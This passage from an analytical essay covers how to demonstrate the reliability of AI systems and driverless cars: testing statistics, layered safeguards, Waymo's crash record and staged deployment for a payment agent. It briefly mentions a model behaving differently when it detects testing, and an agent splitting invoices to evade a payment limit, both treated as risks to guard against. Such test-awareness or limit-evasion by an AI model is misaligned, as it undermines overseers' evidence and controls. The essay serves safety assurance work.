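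A proof may still work for a simple guard around the AI. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that no program was yet simple and well understood enough for a proof to establish its reliability. AI agents can now prove thousands of theorems about ordinary code, so a proof would probably be enough for some guards. If the owner in the example were 99% sure that a guard blocks every catastrophic action, the chance of a catastrophe would be at most 1%, however many actions the AI took. That confidence is plausible if the guard only has to block transfers above a set amount, but much less plausible if it has to recognise advice that will lead an engineer to switch off an alarm.

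Critics of such strict requirements can point out that people fail too. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes using an existing regulatory principle, "globally at least equivalent", which requires an AI component to be at least as safe as the people or conventional system it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce risk because surgeons make many mistakes.

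If people doing the job cause one catastrophe in 10 million actions, showing that an AI is no worse takes 30 million tests without a catastrophe, instead of 3 trillion. The comparison is fair if the AI takes over the same amount of work. If AI is so cheap that people use it for a thousand times as much work, the same rate per action causes a thousand times as much harm. At 10 billion actions a year, that rate would cause 1,000 catastrophes. A fault in one widely used model can also cause failures everywhere on the same day, whereas mistakes by many different people are spread out.

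**Limits on what the AI may do.** The National Research Council committee recommends that developers who can't afford the evidence that a system is dependable make the system do less, and it warns that some systems may be impossible to build acceptably. British nuclear guidelines from 1991 similarly capped the reliability that could be claimed for safety software at one failure in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism.

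The payment company could have ordinary software stop the agent from sending more than $50,000 a day. If someone checks the accounts every evening, the agent can't lose more than that before a person has a chance to notice. This is the best of the three objections, because the limit works even if nobody can estimate how often the AI fails.

Limits can weaken over time, though. The committee describes how pilots may come to depend on a moving map that nobody designed as a critical instrument. Similarly, an AI that only gives advice is effectively in control once people stop checking it. Parts that seem separate can also interact. Engineers simulating one car's electronics found that the airbags would go off if the driver had the radio on and pressed the brake while a rear window was moving.

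Several barriers, like the payment company's three safeguards, need few tests if they fail independently and are tested separately. If four barriers each fail once in 1,000 times, about 3,000 tests of each without a failure, or 12,000 in all, would support a combined failure rate of roughly one in a trillion.

But if one input in a million defeats all four barriers, the system in the example has 10,000 catastrophes a year, and 12,000 tests would almost certainly miss the problem. To avoid assuming independence, a tester can test each barrier on inputs that got past the earlier ones. This eliminates the saving, because collecting 3,000 such inputs takes 3 million attempts for the second barrier, 3 billion for the third and 3 trillion for the fourth.

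Aircraft makers have to justify the assumption that failures are independent. The FAA expects them to study whether a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre could disable several systems at once, and whether the systems share a design or maintenance error. It also limits how much a safety calculation can depend on a part that may have failed without anyone noticing. For certain pairs of failures, the chance that the hidden failure has already happened must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The other failure must have a probability of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, so that the aeroplane keeps some protection after the hidden failure.

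An AI company can apply the same idea by making its barriers as different as possible. Two language models are a poor choice because models often give the same wrong answer. A spending limit, a bank's own checks and a person who can reverse the payment have less in common.

Every assumption of this kind also adds doubt to the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how these doubts combine. If an argument needs 20 claims to be true and an assessor is 95% confident in each, multiplying gives 36% confidence in the conclusion. Adding up the 5% doubts instead leaves no confidence. Under both methods, a more thorough case can receive a lower confidence figure because it lists more claims, each with its own doubt. One remedy is to assign more confidence when two lines of evidence rest on sufficiently different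 mechanisms, but somebody then has to judge how different they are.

Twelve nines are therefore necessary only for an AI that can take irreversible actions on a huge scale with nothing reliable to stop it. An owner who can't demonstrate that level of reliability can usually give the AI less freedom.

### Why AI is harder to assess than flight software

A tester can check flight software against its written requirements, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a general-purpose assistant should do. There is also less time to gather evidence, because the payment agent gets a new model four times a year, while an aircraft can fly with much the same software for years. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which would make passed tests weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

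The inputs also change between testing and use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers failures whose trigger is rare in tests but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car in a cold region.

Srivastava proves how wrong the resulting estimate can be. Suppose a car always fails in snow and never fails otherwise. Snow appears in one test in 10,000, the tester runs only 1,000 tests, and half of the owner's trips are in snow. No method of estimating the failure rate from those tests can guarantee an average error below about 10 percentage points, because a car that is safe in snow would usually produce the same results. The theorem matters for triggers that nobody has thought of, since a tester who thinks of snow can test in it.

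Looking inside the model can reveal some of those triggers, but it isn't a quick way to demonstrate many nines. Srivastava gives a formula for how many samples are enough to estimate the risk with a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state. Even with a perfect probe, the formula gives about 99 million samples for an estimate within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, but a margin of 0.1 points is as large as the whole failure rate at three nines.

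### What the rules ask for in numbers

AI regulation mostly avoids this problem by not setting a maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl compared the main frameworks and found none with a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a conformity assessment, human oversight and extensive documentation, but providers largely certify themselves. A voluntary US government profile for generative AI lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. China's rules depend mainly on how far a service could influence public opinion. The EU law does contain one precise threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations, but it applies to the computation used to train a model, not to how often the model fails.

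Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical tool called RoMA would then check whether a system meets that limit. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the tail of the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer.

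On networks of about 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of an exact calculation. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. The bell curve adds information beyond the tests, so RoMA can support a lower failure rate than the 3/p rule allows. But at one in a billion, the result depends on a part of the curve where the tester has no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always fit a bell curve, for example when language models receive text with typing errors. RoMA also leaves out deliberate attacks.

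Their separation of the two decisions would be useful even with a different tool. Once an authority publishes a number, anyone can calculate how many tests it requires and whether a developer could ever run them. If not, the authority can limit the system's use or refuse approval. Littlewood and Strigini also mention setting a less strict requirement for the start of a system's working life. They add that this should be an open political decision about acceptable risk, because technical evidence alone can't justify it.

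## Gathering evidence during limited use: driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars have already found that some evidence of reliability is impractical to collect before release. In *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is almost eight nines of reliability per mile.

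| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| A rate no worse than that, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

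The figure of 275 million miles comes from the 3/p rule at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

For the last row, the number of miles is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²,

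where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the cars' rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing cars that are no better than people to 5%, and the 0.842 gives cars that really are 20% better an 80% chance of passing. With 5 billion miles, they would have only an even chance.

Billions of miles are needed because a 20% improvement is small. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough. Such cars would have an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths over that distance, while cars as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance.

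In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment the true test. But that makes the public part of the experiment. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, three people will die on average during the test, as many as if humans had driven the same distance. If the cars are ten times as dangerous, the third death will come after about 28 million miles on average. If a regulator stops the test at that point, three people will have died, compared with an average of 0.3 if humans had driven those miles.

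Pedestrians and cyclists bear part of that risk without having agreed to it. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), the outline of a talk on such schemes, concludes that testing a car's safety with nobody at the wheel is itself unsafe, and that building confidence mile by mile won't fix this. The objection is strongest for the first miles, when there is no record and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

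### What 271 million miles have shown

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the crash rates below, and the approximate crash counts are calculated from its figures.

| Crashes involving | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
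|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| An airbag going off | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo could compare injuries long before deaths because injuries are more common. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, reported injuries outnumber deaths 71 to 1, so the same test needs a seventy-first of the miles. The size of Waymo's improvement over human drivers reduces the miles needed further. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate has an 85% chance of showing within 2 million miles that it beats the human benchmark. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the three months to March and covers 2 million in about half a week.

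Soon after the RAND study, the safety engineer Peter Bishop had proposed a shortcut of this kind in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016). He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in most crashes. The shortcut works only if a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. That needs checking, because Waymo has reduced some kinds of crash much more than others. Its injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. So far the shortcut seems to have underestimated the safety gain, as serious crashes have fallen more than injury crashes in general.

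Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At most about three of its crashes can have been fatal, not counting any for which it couldn't get a police report. The national rate implies about three deaths over the same distance, so the published figures are consistent with a death rate anywhere from zero to roughly the national average. In June, Waymo was slightly short of the 275 million miles required if there were no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million.

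Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations provide useful evidence before a fleet is large, but the results depend on how well the company's simulator predicts what the car and everyone around it would have done.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

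The human rates come from police crash records and mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes.

Drivers also leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national estimates, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

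The choice of city makes a larger difference. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The rate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's rate is 90% lower in the first city and 65% lower in the second.

Comparing Kalra and Paddock's injury rate directly with Waymo's could hide almost all of the improvement, because the two rates measure different things. Kalra and Paddock's 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles equal 0.77 per million, barely above Waymo's 0.67. But their figure covers injured people on all American roads, including freeways, and only officially recorded injuries. Waymo's figure is for its vehicles involved in injury crashes on city streets, including crashes where someone only alleged an injury.

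The benchmark also averages over all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. That average suits a city deciding whether to allow the service. A sober, attentive driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi instead would want a stricter comparison, which is hard to make because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using reports from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the cars drove few miles.

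For this comparison, the researchers had to decide what counted as a failure. Companies had reported incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was driving. A stricter or looser judgement would have changed the result, though probably by less for injury crashes.

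IIHS is more worried about the data than about Waymo's cars. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president thinks the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Other critics doubt that the results settle the question. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) adds that even if the cars prove less dangerous, there are better ways to make roads safer. According to Quartz, analysts object that Waymo's record comes from city roads it had mapped in advance. The claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on such roads now looks solid, since both the company and an independent group found reductions of about 80%, but it doesn't extend to deaths, other companies or unfamiliar roads.

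The method can also miss harm that a car contributes to without being in a collision. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records leave out untouched human-driven cars too. That makes the two rates comparable, but the comparison won't show whether driverless cars confuse the people around them more often than human drivers do.

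### New roads and new software

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company had driven too few miles on them. Its most public setback of 2026 came on freeways, in November. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

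California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries an imminent hazard and barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

The 271 million miles did not help here, because the cars had driven them on other roads. A large total of freeway miles would not have been enough either. A car has to pass about 3,000 closures correctly to show that it wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000, however many miles it drives between them.

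The agency had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and the company had taken corrective steps. The problem returned, so a repair needs its own evidence that it works. The agency also acted on entries into construction zones without waiting for injury statistics. That was sensible, since workers are present in those zones and it could have taken many more incidents to detect a significant rise in injuries.

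New software weakens old evidence too, because the old miles were driven by an earlier version. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions. It argues that its checks before each release establish whether the new version is safe, and that the crash record later shows whether those checks work. This is a fair use of the record for small updates, but the freeway incidents show that the checks can miss the same problem twice. At 50 million miles a quarter, a single version would have to stay in use for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

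### When past operation supports the next stage

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes staged release mathematically. At the start, the developer needs enough confidence that the next, limited period will pass without an accident, rather than that the system will be safe for its whole life. If there is no accident, the longer record can justify more driving in the next period.

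How fast this can go depends on what the developer knows beforehand, as a simplified calculation shows. Let θ be the probability, before release, that the system has no dangerous fault. The next stage is r times as long as the record so far, and x is the probability that a faulty system would have produced that record without failing. The chance of a failure in the next stage is then

(1 − θ)(x − x¹⁺ʳ)/(θ + (1 − θ)x).

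Nobody knows x, so a cautious developer uses the value that gives the highest risk. At that value, a fault is rare enough to have gone undetected so far but common enough to appear soon.

| Length of next stage | Risk if 90% sure of no fault | Risk if 50% sure | Risk starting from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the record | 0.4% | 2.6% | 9% |
| As long as the record | 2.6% | 17% | 50% |
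| Nine times the record | 7.1% | 40% | 90% |

The last column uses Littlewood and Wright's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge. A developer who is 90% sure can double the amount of use at a risk of less than 3%. But the first stage has no earlier use to draw on, so its risk can be as high as 10%. Strigini (2021) also concludes from the RAND figures that evidence from before a car starts driving must be taken into account, and that the task may be very hard even then.

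Several conditions have to hold before past use can count towards the next stage.

- **The system is the same.** *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence across a software change, but they assume that the change was an improvement. Somebody has to justify that assumption.
- **The inputs are the same.** Streets don't count for freeways, and small invoices may not count for large ones.
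- **The people around it are the same.** Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in difficult situations, so the record belongs to the cars and the staff together. It would mean less if the company cut the staff.
- **Someone counts every use and notices every failure.** If only half the failures come to light, the true failure rate is twice the recorded one.
- **The uses are varied enough.** Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the software has no fault, and a 5% chance that its runs tend to succeed or fail together. By a formula in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), no clean record, however long, can then support more than about 91% confidence in a low failure rate. If the software can't be faultless, a very long clean record can even reduce the confidence that the assessor may claim, because it starts to suggest that the runs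 were repeating each other.

### A ladder for the payment agent

Other AI systems can follow the same course, preferably with the rules written down first:

1. Start with work in which a failure costs little and someone can put it right.
2. Before each stage, fix the number of uses and the number of failures that will permit the next one.
3. Keep each stage small enough that its expected loss stays within a stated limit, even at the highest failure rate that the evidence allows.
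4. List the events that will stop the system at once, including near misses.

The third rule gives a simple formula. By the 3/p rule, n clean uses show a failure rate below about 3/n. If a failure costs at most L and the company accepts an expected loss of B per stage, the next stage can have

m = n × B/(3L)

uses. Suppose the payment company lets its agent pay invoices of up to $1,000, so that a wrong payment costs at most $1,100 including staff time, and it accepts an expected loss of $10,000 per stage. Each stage can then be about three times as long as the clean record before it. The company begins with 3,000 clean tests on such invoices, which cost $16,500.

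| Stage | Failure rate at most | Live payments | Highest expected loss | Go on if total wrong payments are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | $9,900 | 1 or none |
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 22,000 | $9,700 | 1 or none |
| 3 | 1 in 7,100 | 64,000 | $9,900 | 4 or fewer |
| Finished | 1 in 10,700 | | | |

The plan permits a few failures, so its stages are shorter than the formula would allow with a clean record. An agent that fails once in 100,000 payments has about a 93% chance of passing the tests and completing every stage. That would demonstrate four nines with $16,500 of tests and about one wrong payment, instead of $165,000 of tests. An agent that fails once in 1,000 payments might pass the tests, but it would make about nine wrong payments in stage 1 and have almost no chance of reaching stage 2.

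The company should also stop if the agent tries to pay a blocked account or to split an invoice to get under the $1,000 limit, even if ordinary software prevents the payment. These attempts are the equivalent of driverless cars entering a construction zone. The company should also stop if it no longer receives suppliers' statements, because it needs them to count failures.

Larger invoices need a separate series of stages, starting with new tests. If a wrong payment can cost $10,100, each stage can be only a third as long as the record before it. Gaining a nine then takes about eight stages without a failure, compared with fewer than two for the smaller invoices. The company could speed this up by accepting a larger loss per stage, or by holding large payments for a day so that fewer mistakes become losses.

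### Where limited use can't supply the evidence

When nobody can undo the harm, each stage can add very little to the record. If the owner of a system will accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe in each stage, B/L is 0.01 and the next stage can be only 1/300 as long as the record so far. Doubling the record takes about 208 stages. This is the earlier requirement of 300 clean tests per use, met gradually. Driverless cars are exempt only because human drivers also kill people, so a city can accept some deaths during the trial if it expects fewer than before. That comparison isn't available for an AI system that creates a new kind of catastrophe.

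A record of use also provides no evidence about failures that nobody notices. The payment agent could reveal suppliers' bank details in its emails even if every payment was correct and every statement matched. The company would have to look for the leak directly, for example by planting false details and checking whether anyone uses them. Inputs can also get worse because the earlier stages went well, since fraudsters may ignore an agent that handles a few thousand small invoices but study it once it handles a million.

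Finally, the company may replace the system before the record is long enough. Suppose it handles 600,000 invoices of up to $1,000 a year and waits 60 days after each stage for suppliers' statements to reveal mistakes. Completing all the stages then takes about eight months, but the agent gets a new model every three months, so no version would finish. Most of the eight months is spent waiting. If suppliers confirmed each payment within a week, the stages would take about 11 weeks, and a version could just finish before it was replaced.
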